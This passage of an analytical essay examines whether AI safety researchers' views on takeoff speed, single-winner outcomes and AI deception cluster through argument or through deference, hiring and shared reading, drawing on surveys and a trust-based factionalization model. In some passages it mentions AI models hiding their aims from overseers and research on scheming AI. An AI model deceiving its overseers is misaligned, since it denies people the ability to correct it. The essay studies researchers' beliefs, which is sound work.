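Each of the four results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But they are far from independent, because they all stem from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to the factor for a single result.

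Another possible reason the experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters is that they expect technology in general to move quickly. Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

These results count against the sceptics' habit of assuming slow change, at least in AI, but they don't show that the concerned side is right about catastrophe. Across the tournament, accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. The concerned participants in the 2023 project were also recruited separately from the domain experts, so they can't be credited with the experts' accuracy. And someone could have predicted all these scores while expecting a slow takeoff, many AIs and no deception.

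### Changes of mind

People who change their minds offer a more direct test, because the argument from speed implies that those who revise their view of takeoff should usually revise their view of polarity too. In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario, but that scenario combined takeoff and polarity, so their answers can't show whether the two views changed together.

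Christiano's case is more useful. If he did change his mind about takeoff between 2019 and 2026, the argument from speed implies that he should also have moved towards expecting a single winner. But he worries about theft, which would shorten the leader's lead, and in the model above a shorter lead is a reason to expect several AIs even in a fast takeoff. He already expected deception, so he could not have moved much further towards expecting it.

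Yudkowsky's case is less of a test, because he came to rely less on speed without clearly changing his view of takeoff itself.

When researchers change their view of deception, whether they should also change their view of takeoff depends on why. Someone who becomes more worried after seeing a model mislead its testers has learned little about how quickly AI will improve, so they can reasonably keep their view of takeoff. But if they become more worried because they now expect AIs to surpass their testers within weeks, they should revise both views. Shah had separate reasons for the two beliefs and so could also revise one without the other.

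Repeated surveys of the same people could show how common each kind of change is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answered a question about AI's effect on society in the summer of 2025 and again in 2026, along with questions about when AGI will arrive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces the panel's next round, in which members estimated the chance that AI will directly kill more than 10% of the world's population. Adding separate questions about takeoff, polarity and deception to two rounds of such a panel would show whether people revise their views on all three together.

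## The case that mentors, employers and peers explain the pattern

Researchers who share assumptions about AI may have picked them up from each other. On this view, a researcher expects a fast takeoff, a single winner and a deceptive AI mainly because the people around her do. If she had trained elsewhere, she would probably hold a different set of beliefs.

### Four ways for colleagues to agree

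Colleagues can come to agree in at least four ways:

- Deference: a newcomer adopts a belief because someone she trusts holds it, without checking the reasons.
- Pressure to conform: she has doubts but keeps quiet about them, because disagreeing could cost her friends, funding or a job. In time the doubts may fade.
- Hiring: nobody changes their mind, but the organisation recruits people who already agree with it, and people who disagree leave or never apply.
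- Shared reading: colleagues read the same few authors, whose arguments persuade each of them separately.

All four make a workplace look equally united from outside, but they predict different things.

| What to look at | Deference | Pressure to conform | Hiring | Shared reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before joining | Varied | Varied | Already similar | Similar among those who had read the authors |
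| Anonymous and signed answers | The same | Different | The same | The same |
| A mentor changes her mind but doesn't say why | Students follow | Students follow in public | No effect | No effect |
| Outsiders who have read the same books | No special agreement | No special agreement | No special agreement | Agree with the group |

Suppose 80% of an institute's staff expect a fast takeoff, compared with 40% of the field. If 65% of the same staff already expected one when they applied, recruitment accounts for 25 of the 40 points, and whatever changed their minds later accounts for the other 15. Both figures have to describe the same people, because if the institute compared its current staff with everyone it had ever hired, the departure of people who disagreed would look like persuasion. No AI safety organisation seems to have published figures like these.

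Mentors, employers and peers can explain why beliefs cluster only if people take several beliefs from the same source. A newcomer who trusts one expert on takeoff may trust another on deception, so agreement on one question needn't extend to the other. Suppose two equally popular teachers give opposite answers to both questions. If a share *q* of newcomers rely on the same teacher for both, and the rest pick a teacher separately for each question, the correlation between the two beliefs is *q*.

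### Whom forum users say they trust

Sam Clarke, one of the three researchers behind the 2021 survey, worried that very few people were forming their own views about when advanced AI would arrive. In his Effective Altruism Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he suspected that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. Others would then hear the same estimate repeatedly, mistake each repetition for new evidence and become overconfident. He also feared that people who mostly talked to each other would converge on similar dates without good reason. He added that this isn't always bad, since it can lead different groups to do serious work on different assumptions.

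The post advertised a survey, which 91 users of that forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. Respondents named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order, and could name themselves. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that the two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

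Clarke and a colleague then grouped names whose views seemed to rest on similar assumptions or arguments. The Open Philanthropy cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", a forecasting method that Cotra developed. The MIRI cluster contained Yudkowsky and MIRI itself. Kokotajlo was the third cluster, people's own views were the fourth, and everyone else went into the fifth. Clarke described this as one reasonable grouping among several.

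The organisers used their judgement to sort the trusted names into these clusters. The clusters don't show that respondents themselves divided into an Open Philanthropy camp and a MIRI camp. One could test that with the public, anonymised answers by checking whether people who named Cotra first tended to name Christiano or Karnofsky next, or whether many of them named Yudkowsky.

The grouping also fits views on timelines better than views on takeoff, polarity and deception. On those three topics, Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* is much closer to Yudkowsky's views than to what Christiano wrote in 2019, yet Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky are in different clusters. The survey didn't cover these topics, and someone who trusts Cotra's timelines might ignore her views on deception.

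Respondents also volunteered to take part, and Clarke doubted that they were representative even of the two forums. He was surprised by how many people cited their own view, and wondered whether people with their own view were more eager to answer because having one is "cool". A reader thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" One respondent thought they had probably put down their own view, but later admitted that it came as much from absorbing the beliefs of people around them as from evaluating evidence.

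Deference may also be indirect. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people on the list themselves deferred to Cotra, Yudkowsky or others in the main clusters.

An experiment could get around some of this. A reader of Clarke's first post proposed asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. Suppose a person starts at 20% and sees an expert's estimate of 60%. If she just adopts the expert's number, she will say 60%. If she treats the estimate as a separate piece of evidence, one rule is to multiply the odds:

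$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.375,\quad\text{which is a probability of about 27\%}$$

To test for camps, the organisers could tell half the participants that an estimate came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an outsider. If people moved further towards the estimate when it was attributed to a colleague, the difference would measure how much the source mattered, since the number and the reasons would be identical.

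### Reasons that are really testimony

People can also defer without noticing, as a forum user called Emrik pointed out in reply to Clarke. When someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may believe that the reasons persuaded them. Emrik thought they were often using the reasons as an excuse to trust the speaker. The reasons have usually been filtered, too. The speaker might have left out the counterarguments, and the listener might have sought out that speaker for his known views. Clarke replied that he had made this mistake many times himself.

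If Emrik is right, asking researchers to explain how their beliefs are connected is a weaker test than it seems. A student who has learned "fast, therefore unipolar" from a mentor can repeat the inference as easily as the beliefs it connects. A harder test would be to give her an objection that her mentor never discussed. She could say which step it affects if she had checked the argument, but would probably have to ask if she had only heard it.

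*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may even notice their confusion and believe the conclusions anyway. Such a group may seem to agree because of shared reading, but its members are mostly deferring to whoever chose the texts.

Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, said that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain milestone. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembered the milestone, but he remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen people's agreement was therefore little more evidence than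 Hassabis's opinion alone, although Hassabis was a good source.

Emrik also pointed to laboratory experiments on information cascades, in which people reasonably copy earlier choices and the group can settle on a wrong answer. Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether they expect a fast or a slow takeoff, and each has private evidence that is right two times out of three. If the first two say "slow", the third should say "slow" too, even if her own evidence points to "fast", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If people follow their own evidence whenever the total evidence is evenly balanced, about one sequence in five ends with everybody repeating the wrong answer. If 51 researchers each reported only what their own evidence indicated, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

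### A model in which trust alone creates packages

A cascade explains how people come to agree on one question, but not why their answers to several questions are correlated. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, by the philosophers Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), uses a computer model to study how such correlations could arise. The simulated agents seek the truth, share evidence honestly and face no social pressure, but they give less weight to evidence from agents who disagree with them.

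The basic version has two unrelated questions and works as follows:

1. For each question there is a familiar action, which succeeds half the time, and a new one, which actually succeeds slightly more often. Agents know only that the new action is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random probability that it's better.
2. In every round, agents who favour the new action try it several times. Those who favour the familiar one stick with it and produce no new evidence.
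3. Everyone sees everyone else's results.
4. Each agent decides how far to believe each result, updates both probabilities, and the next round begins.

If agents simply believed all the results, the whole group would always end up agreeing, though occasionally on the wrong answer. Weatherall and O'Connor changed the fourth step. Their agents measure how far apart they are from the agent reporting a result, using both questions at once. If *x* and *y* are two agents' probabilities on questions 1 and 2, the distance is

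$$d=\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2}$$

This is 0 for agents who agree about everything and about 1.41 for agents who are certain of opposite answers to both. The probability an agent gives to the reported result *E* being real is then

$$P_{\text{new}}(E)=\max\{1-d\,m\,(1-P_{\text{old}}(E)),\;0\}$$

where *m* is the level of mistrust and *P*<sub>old</sub>(*E*) is how likely the agent thought such a result was beforehand. The agent works out what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, then averages the two using this probability.

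When *d* × *m* equals 1, the formula returns the old probability, so the report has no effect. Above 1, the agent thinks the result less likely than she did before hearing the report, and her belief moves away from the view the result supports. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which she ignores such reports instead.

They ran every combination of settings 1,024 times. In the simplest case, half the agents began certain of one answer to the first question, half began certain of the other, and their views on the second question were random. When the group later split over the second question, it tended to split along the same line. The correlation between agents' views on the two questions was higher than when agents judged each question separately, at every level of mistrust and across all the settings tested.

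The same thing happened when agents started with random views on both questions. With little mistrust, nearly all groups settled on the truth. As mistrust rose, groups split over one question and then over both, and the two beliefs again correlated more than they would have if they had formed separately. The result was similar with three questions, though the increase in correlation was usually smaller.

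Very high mistrust reduced the correlation. Groups then broke into four camps, one for each combination of answers, and members of each camp trusted nobody outside it. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that this is still factionalism, though the correlation coefficient doesn't capture most of it.

Agents also split more easily when they judge each other on more questions. They stop influencing each other when *d* × *m* reaches 1, and the greatest possible distance grows with the number of questions. A permanent split therefore needs mistrust of at least 1 with one question, 0.71 with two and 0.58 with three. If AI researchers judge each other on takeoff, polarity and deception together, it takes less mistrust to divide them than if they judge each other on takeoff alone.

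Mistrust also made the agents less accurate. Agents with a false belief had stopped testing the new action, so they could only learn from agents who were still testing it, and they no longer believed those agents.

### Takeoff and deception in the model

In an invented example from AI risk, Ana and Dev both give deception a 50% chance but disagree about takeoff. Their colleague Ben gives fast takeoff 90% and deception 80%, and reports an experiment in which a model hid its aims. Ana and Dev agree that such a result is 80% likely if AIs are going to be deceptive and 20% likely if they aren't. If they both fully believed Ben's report, they would both raise their estimate of deception from 50% to 80%.

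Suppose instead that they follow the formula with mistrust set at 1.5. Ben then reports a second, similar result, and we assume for simplicity that his own views stay fixed.

| | Ana | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fast takeoff | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of deception at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Distance from Ben at the start | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Probability of deception after one report | 67% | 42% |
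| Probability of deception after two reports | 84% | 31% |

For Dev, the chance that the first result is real is 1 − 0.85 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 0.36. His new probability of deception is 0.36 × 80% + 0.64 × 20%, or about 42%. In the milder version of the model, his estimate would stay at 50%, and Ana's would still move away from his.

Neither thinks fast takeoff has anything to do with deception. If they had judged Ben only by his views on deception, they would have reacted the same way. But after two reports, the person who expects a fast takeoff also expects deception, and the person who expects a slow one doesn't.

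If Ben had expected a slow takeoff, Dev would have ended up expecting deception and Ana doubting it, instead of the reverse. In the version of Weatherall and O'Connor's model where agents start out divided on the first question, which side ended up with which answer to the second also varied at random from run to run. Good arguments, by contrast, should lead people to a particular pairing of beliefs, such as a fast takeoff with a unipolar outcome.

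The combination of beliefs in each camp is only weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If trust alone had split the field into two opposed groups, "fast" would have been paired with "unipolar" about half the time. Finding that pairing therefore favours the explanation from argument by a factor of at most two. Adding deception gives two opposed groups four ways to divide the answers, which raises the limit to four. The field has only one history, so nobody can check whether the same combination would form again.

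Weatherall and O'Connor present the model as showing how factions could arise, not how any actual factions arose. They note that a different rule could have the opposite effect. If agents judged each other by whichever belief they were closest on, discussing more questions would give them more reasons to listen to each other. People who agree about deception might then trust each other even if they disagree about takeoff. Mistrust can also be useful when some participants are trying to mislead the rest, which no agent in the model does.

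There is some evidence that people behave like the agents. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person had different political beliefs. Commenting on Clarke's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference" in AI risk. If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, argues that current systems can't lead to AGI, safety researchers who don't take him seriously might end up expecting AGI even sooner. That is the model's backfire effect, although Miller was describing a possibility, not a measured result. Sceptics in the 2023 debate who said they would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers were closer to the milder version.

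Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the starting division could be any identity that affects whom people trust, not just a belief. In AI risk, it could be an employer. Staff at two organisations might begin with the same range of views, slightly distrust results from the other organisation, and gradually adopt different sets of beliefs without anyone telling them what to think.

### One community or several

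The model leaves out the forums, reading lists and careers advice through which people get to know each other. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe four activities that sustain it: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

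Ahmed presented the work at a Stanford workshop, and Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarised it in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. Forums quickly record what the community knows. The AI Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, so it partly takes the place of a journal. Forecasts give people a reason to join, especially when AI advances faster than forecasters expected. Ahmed considered research the most important of the four activities and prizes the least important.

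In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described a "canon" that newcomers read: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books. This supports the idea that shared reading helps produce the clusters. Field's survey supports it too, since only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, an idea that safety researchers often use. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to enter the field.

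But a canon that everyone reads can't explain why the field divides. If every researcher took the same views on takeoff and deception from *Superintelligence*, those views wouldn't vary, so they couldn't be correlated. Shared reading produces clusters of beliefs only if different groups read different authors, or read the same authors but trust different ones. Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain what holds the community together, so their study is better evidence of why safety researchers differ from outsiders than of why they differ from each other.

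People at the Stanford workshop similarly noted that AI safety researchers may understand key concepts differently or disagree about which areas deserve attention. Ahmed's interviewees also had mixed motives. Most struck Ahmed as very earnest, but some didn't identify with effective altruism or longtermism. Many seemed to want a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma, which would give them something to lose by disagreeing with it. Ahmed is openly critical of the field and said in the interview that many researchers consider its claims pseudoscientific, so another observer might have described the same people more kindly.

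### Funding, hiring and shared offices

Transformer gives the most detailed account of the field's practical ties. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder. A small group of donors close to effective altruism funds several programmes that train new researchers, including MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

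A programme like that could spread beliefs in three of the four ways at once, because it selects applicants, gives them a mentor and introduces them to the same papers. If its graduates agree with their mentors, a survey taken afterwards can't show which of these was responsible. It would take little effort to ask applicants about takeoff, polarity and deception before the selection and again a year later, using the rejected applicants as a comparison group.

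Employers often hire people they already know. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. METR has recruited from leading AI companies and from organisations connected with effective altruism, including Coefficient. Colleagues are therefore likely to share friends and a background, but employers who hire acquaintances may care more about competence and trustworthiness than about views on takeoff.

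Employers do sometimes consider candidates' opinions. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that the safety organisation Resolution offered him a research post after a few informal chats, since the people there already knew him. He said it then withdrew the offer because it worried that his publicly expressed political views would make it harder to recruit other researchers. This is only his side of the story, and the opinions concerned politics, not AI takeover. But it shows that an employer can reject a candidate over views it doesn't object to itself, because it expects other potential recruits to object.

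Most of the evidence for pressure to conform concerns what people say in public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through research papers looking for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. One person did not sign Max Tegmark's statement for fear of professional consequences. In all of these cases, private beliefs could be much more varied than the public record.

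Funders, researchers and their friends also work in the same few buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. According to Transformer, this creates a bubble where people may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming" AI, which points out that a small, overlapping set of authors produces most of the research claiming to find such behaviour. The paper suggests that researchers who are already worried may read too much into their results. If so, belief in AI deception could spread within a particular group of colleagues even though they all cite experiments.

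Proximity doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. The eight DeepMind colleagues who rated Yudkowsky's arguments still disagreed about takeoff. Funding hasn't made views uniform either. The largest funder paid for the 2023 project in which half the participants were sceptics.

### When it makes sense to trust a colleague

A researcher who believed only what she had verified herself would have very little to work with, and in this field there may be little independent checking to rely on. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and Navaie coded them alone.

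Buck Shlegeris, whom Ngo placed in the Constellation cluster, has defended believing things on trust. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Shlegeris wrote that a short argument had convinced him that AI safety mattered: superintelligence would be a big deal, and it wasn't clear how to choose a good goal for one. He later realised that the argument had hidden assumptions. One was about takeoff, since it's less clear that AI would lead to extinction if its power grows gradually. He still thought he had been right to accept the conclusion, but he regretted not knowing that the argument had gaps.

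Shlegeris takes his suggestion from software that checks mathematical proofs. In one such program, a user who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry", and the program treats that step as true and checks the rest. Shlegeris thinks people should know where the "sorrys" are in their own beliefs. A researcher might write, "I expect a single winner because takeoff will be fast, and I expect a fast takeoff because Yudkowsky does." She is still deferring to him, but she knows which belief depends on him and what would change if he were wrong.

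Ngo replied that this works badly when a whole community shares an error. Shlegeris had said that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved in effective altruism. Ngo answered that on any subject the movement gets systematically wrong, longer involvement would make people's opinions worse, and members wouldn't notice because they would all be wrong together. He also objected to equating a movement's experts with people who have good opinions. Someone who wants to defer sensibly about takeoff could also ask economists or historians of technology.

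Deferring to an expert can make each researcher more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 25 researchers each have a 60% chance of being right about takeoff, and one outside expert has an 80% chance. Any researcher who defers to the expert raises her own chance to 80%. But if the researchers think independently and take a vote, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, compared with 80% if they all defer.

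They can avoid this by keeping two estimates, one based on their own evidence and one that also takes the expert's view into account. They report the first in surveys and act on the second. Emrik thought the two were hard to keep separate in practice. A comment on *Dangers of deference* suggests instead that researchers who want to make progress at the frontier of a subject should be especially wary of deferring on that subject, while people in other roles can defer more freely. By that reasoning, someone who studies deception should form her own view of it but could reasonably adopt someone else's view on takeoff.

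A mentor may pass on arguments as well as conclusions. Suppose a student learns from her mentor that a short takeoff leaves rivals no time to catch up. The argument is as good as it would be if she had thought of it herself. She got the belief from her mentor but keeps it because of the argument, so the social explanation and the explanation from argument are both true.

A researcher's response to new facts would show whether she understood her mentor's argument for a single winner or learned only its conclusion. If AI companies became unable to stop rivals from stealing their models, and she understood the argument, she should immediately become less confident in a single winner, even if she still expected a fast takeoff. If she had learned only the conclusion, she would probably wait to hear what her mentor thinks.

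## How schools of thought are tested for in philosophy and economics

Philosophers and economists have long suspected that their fields divide into camps, and some have run surveys to check. These surveys give an idea of how strongly experts' beliefs usually correlate, which makes it easier to judge whether a correlation among AI risk researchers is weak or strong.

### How tightly philosophers' views go together

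Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, put 30 questions to the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, and 931 replied. Their second survey, held in 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), had 100 questions and 1,785 respondents from a wider group of 7,685.

| Pair of answers | Survey | r |
|---|---|---|
| God exists; the universe suits life because someone designed it | 2020 | 0.72 |
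| The mind is physical; consciousness is not physical (dualism) | 2020 | −0.69 |
| There are moral facts; moral judgements can be true or false | 2009 | 0.56 |
| The mind is physical; God does not exist | 2009 | 0.39 |
| Philosophy should follow natural science (naturalism); moral judgements aren't true or false | 2009 | 0.20 |

The second row is the most useful comparison. Professional philosophers know that dualism and physicalism contradict each other, but the correlation is still well short of −1 because people hedge and interpret the same label differently. Beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception have no logical connection this strong, so a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them would be remarkably high.

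A correlation of 0.2 is stronger than it sounds. In the 2009 survey, 70% of philosophers who denied that moral judgements are true or false were naturalists, compared with 52% of those who disagreed. The fiftieth strongest correlation, out of about 2,000 pairs of answers, was only 0.24. By that standard, the correlation of −0.25 between safety leaders' expected AGI dates and their estimates of risk is fairly strong, if it's real, and Clarke's "only weak correlations" might be quite ordinary.

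### What factor analysis does

With 30 questions there are hundreds of correlations, too many to take in one by one. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that would account for most of them. If pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in chemistry and algebra, a single "science" score predicts all three marks fairly well. The method finds such scores from the correlations alone, with no information about what the subjects are. A question's "loading" is its correlation with the score.

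Bourget and Chalmers mainly used a closely related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation between people, then repeats this for the remaining variation. They kept seven components from the 2009 survey and rotated them so that each depended on fewer questions. The one they labelled "anti-naturalism" had high loadings for belief in a strong form of free will (0.66), a non-physical mind (0.63) and God (0.63). They could interpret four others, which they labelled objectivism, rationalism, anti-realism and externalism.

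Bourget and Chalmers couldn't label the last two components. One combined the view that a teletransporter would kill you with a duty-based ethics, a refusal to divert a runaway trolley and a theory of time. The ethics and the trolley choice are obviously connected, but Bourget and Chalmers called the connection with the other two views "more mysterious". The make-up of both components also depended on the method used. So views can cluster statistically even when no one can find an argument linking them, and a cluster can also be partly an accident of the analysis.

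In 2013 Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophical views tend to come in packages. In their larger survey, however, they found some small clusters of views but no large ones. The two biggest components explained 12.3% and 8.8% of the variation, and a person's answers to ten well-chosen questions explained only about 12% of the variation in answers overall. Bourget and Chalmers warn that such results depend heavily on which questions a survey includes.

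The percentages are also hard to compare across surveys. If *k* questions all correlate equally at *r*, the first component explains this share of the variation:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If the 101 answers in the 2020 analysis were unrelated, the first component would explain about 1% of the variance. A share of 12.3% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.11. With only three questions, one each for takeoff, polarity and deception, the first component would explain 33% even if the beliefs were unrelated, so a share of one third would not be evidence that AI risk researchers' views cluster.

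A factor also describes answers, not groups of people, so even a strong one doesn't show that philosophers fall into camps.

### Where philosophers trained

Where philosophers trained was only weakly related to their views. In the 2009 survey, the average absolute correlation between having a PhD from the United States and the main answers was 0.09. In 2020, no correlation between PhD region and views was stronger than 0.2.

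This doesn't rule out influence from teachers, because "the United States" covers hundreds of supervisors who disagree. If half of them taught one view and half the other, their students could copy them exactly and region still wouldn't predict the students' views. A survey of AI risk researchers that recorded only "Berkeley" or "London" would have the same problem.

Philosophers' answers correlated more strongly with the dead philosophers they identified with. Those who identified with Hume were more likely to be naturalists (0.24) and to doubt that there are moral facts (0.23). But someone may identify with Hume because they already agree with him.

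The same question about cause and effect applies to specialists' views. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Many probably chose the subject because they were religious. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data can't show whether philosophers' views influence their specialisation or the reverse. The same difficulty arises with AI safety researchers, because their existing views affect whether they enter the field.

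Some respondents to the 2020 survey had also answered in 2009. Among them, the popularity of most views changed by less than two percentage points. This suggests that philosophers rarely change their minds, though changes in opposite directions would cancel out in these totals.

### Do economists have camps?

Economists often describe a split between "freshwater" departments such as Chicago, which are friendlier to free markets, and "saltwater" ones on the coasts, which are friendlier to government intervention. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested for this split using 80 policy questions answered publicly by a panel of 41 economists from seven top American departments.

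To estimate how much disagreement to expect without camps, they simulated many panels in which everyone had the same chances of agreeing, disagreeing or being uncertain about a given question. They then checked whether the real economists differed from each other by more than the simulated ones did.

Across all the questions, economists' answers varied more than in the simulations, because some economists were more likely to be uncertain or to reject the majority view. But on questions where free-market and interventionist camps should have answered differently, the variation was no greater than in the simulations (p = 0.70).

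Gordon and Dahl then calculated how closely each of the 820 possible pairs of economists agreed, after allowing for the popularity of each answer. The average correlation was 0.083. Working in the same department added only 0.008, as did having a PhD from the same university, and neither difference could be distinguished from zero. They also searched for clusters and found three or four people with unusual views, but no camps of roughly equal size.

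Training did seem to affect confidence. Economists with a Chicago PhD rated theirs about 1.5 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those with a Berkeley PhD. Disagreement was much rarer on questions with a large academic literature. If AI risk resembles economics in this respect, wide disagreement about takeoff may partly reflect how little direct evidence there is.

### The same panel, a different answer

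Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, studied the same panel after it had added members and questions. They thought Gordon and Dahl had been wrong to look for clusters, because beliefs can be aligned without people falling into separate groups. Beliefs are aligned when, for example, a person's view on the minimum wage helps predict her view on bank bailouts.

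A principal component analysis of 47 economists found one clear dimension, running from free markets to government intervention. It explained only 10–12% of the variation, but in 1,000 trials with randomly rearranged data, the first component never explained that much. Among the 31 economists who answered both an earlier and a later set of questions, scores from the two sets correlated at 0.85.

An economist's current department helped predict their position on this dimension. Faculty at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley were more interventionist than those at Chicago, Stanford and Yale. Where economists had trained did not help predict their position, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected. Economists who shared more co-authors also held more similar views.

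Van Gunten and colleagues took this as a sign that departments hire people who already agree with them. That's plausible, but the researchers measured people's views only after they were hired, and the new hires might also have come to agree with their colleagues after joining. Similarly, co-authors may choose each other for their views or grow more alike by working together.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since neither found economists divided into two hostile groups. Gordon and Dahl thought the remaining disagreement was idiosyncratic, but Van Gunten and colleagues showed that part of it followed a pattern. Their result seems more convincing because they used more questions and a method suited to gradual differences.

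The pattern was stronger in representative surveys of American economists from 2000 and 2011. Van Gunten, in *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data*, found that one free-market dimension explained 31–33% of the variation in 33 beliefs, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.3 by the formula above. The free-market dimension explained 49% of the variation in another survey, whose designers chose questions to reveal free-market views.

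Van Gunten also found that only about 40% to 75% of economists organised their beliefs in the expected way. A correlation across a whole field can therefore come from only some of its members. The other economists might hold strong opinions that didn't fit the pattern, so a researcher with a middling score isn't necessarily a moderate.

Economists' politics also correlate with their technical findings. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) predicted economists' political leanings from phrases in their articles, then compared those leanings with published estimates of how top earners' taxable income responds to tax. The optimal top tax rate fell from 84% using the most left-wing economists' estimate to 58% using the most right-wing economists', according to the abstract quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution. The link persisted even though these economists were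 estimating the same quantity and shared a method and a literature. An AI risk researcher's sincere estimate of takeoff speed could likewise depend on an outlook she already had.

### A questionnaire for AI risk researchers

None of these studies could separate the effects of argument from those of influence, mostly because they measured people too late, but a study of AI risk researchers could do better.

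It would start with separate questions about each belief, worded so that no definition of takeoff mentions the number of AIs, as one did in an earlier questionnaire. The organisers could ask for three probabilities:

- that AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them within a year;
- that one AI system or project then has the power to overrule all the others;
- that the most capable AIs hide their aims from the people overseeing them.

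Respondents shouldn't have to assume a catastrophe, because that assumption changes what their answers mean. The organisers would also need to ask three or four differently worded questions about each belief. Factor analysis could then show whether the takeoff questions form their own factor or share one with the questions on other beliefs.

Question order can also affect answers. In the 2020 philosophy survey, the share of respondents who would divert a trolley to save five people differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether the question about pushing a man off a bridge came first. Most other pairs of questions Bourget and Chalmers tested showed no clear effect, but the organisers should still randomise the order.

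Next come the conditional probabilities. Each person would say how likely a unipolar outcome is if takeoff is fast, and how likely it is if takeoff is slow, then do the same for deception. These answers show how much of a correlation people's own reasoning can explain. If the average gap between the two conditional answers is *g*, and the gap is unrelated to how likely people think a fast takeoff is, reasoning alone should produce a correlation of roughly

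$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = g \times \frac{\text{spread of answers on takeoff}}{\text{spread of answers on polarity}}$$

where spread means standard deviation. Suppose both spreads are 25 percentage points and the observed correlation is 0.5. If people give a unipolar outcome 70% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one, their reasoning accounts for all of it. If they give 45% and 35%, it accounts for only 0.1.

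The other 0.4 would have to come from people who expect a fast takeoff and who also give a unipolar outcome a higher chance than others do *even if takeoff is slow*. Takeoff speed can't be their reason for that, but they might have learned both beliefs from the same person or hold some broader conviction, such as that intelligence is extremely powerful.

General worry could also make beliefs about takeoff and deception correlate. Adjusting for it by comparing people who give the same probability of catastrophe is risky. Expecting a fast takeoff or deceptive AI can itself raise that probability, so the adjustment could create a negative correlation, as selective entry into the field can. A safer measure of general worry would be how much people worry about unrelated dangers, such as asteroids or volcanoes.

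Finally, respondents would name their employers, mentors and the first few things they read about AI risk, with dates. In a field this small, those details could identify people, so an outside body should hold the data.

### How many people it would take

The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a correlation if it really exists. Using Fisher's scale, the number of people needed is

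$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

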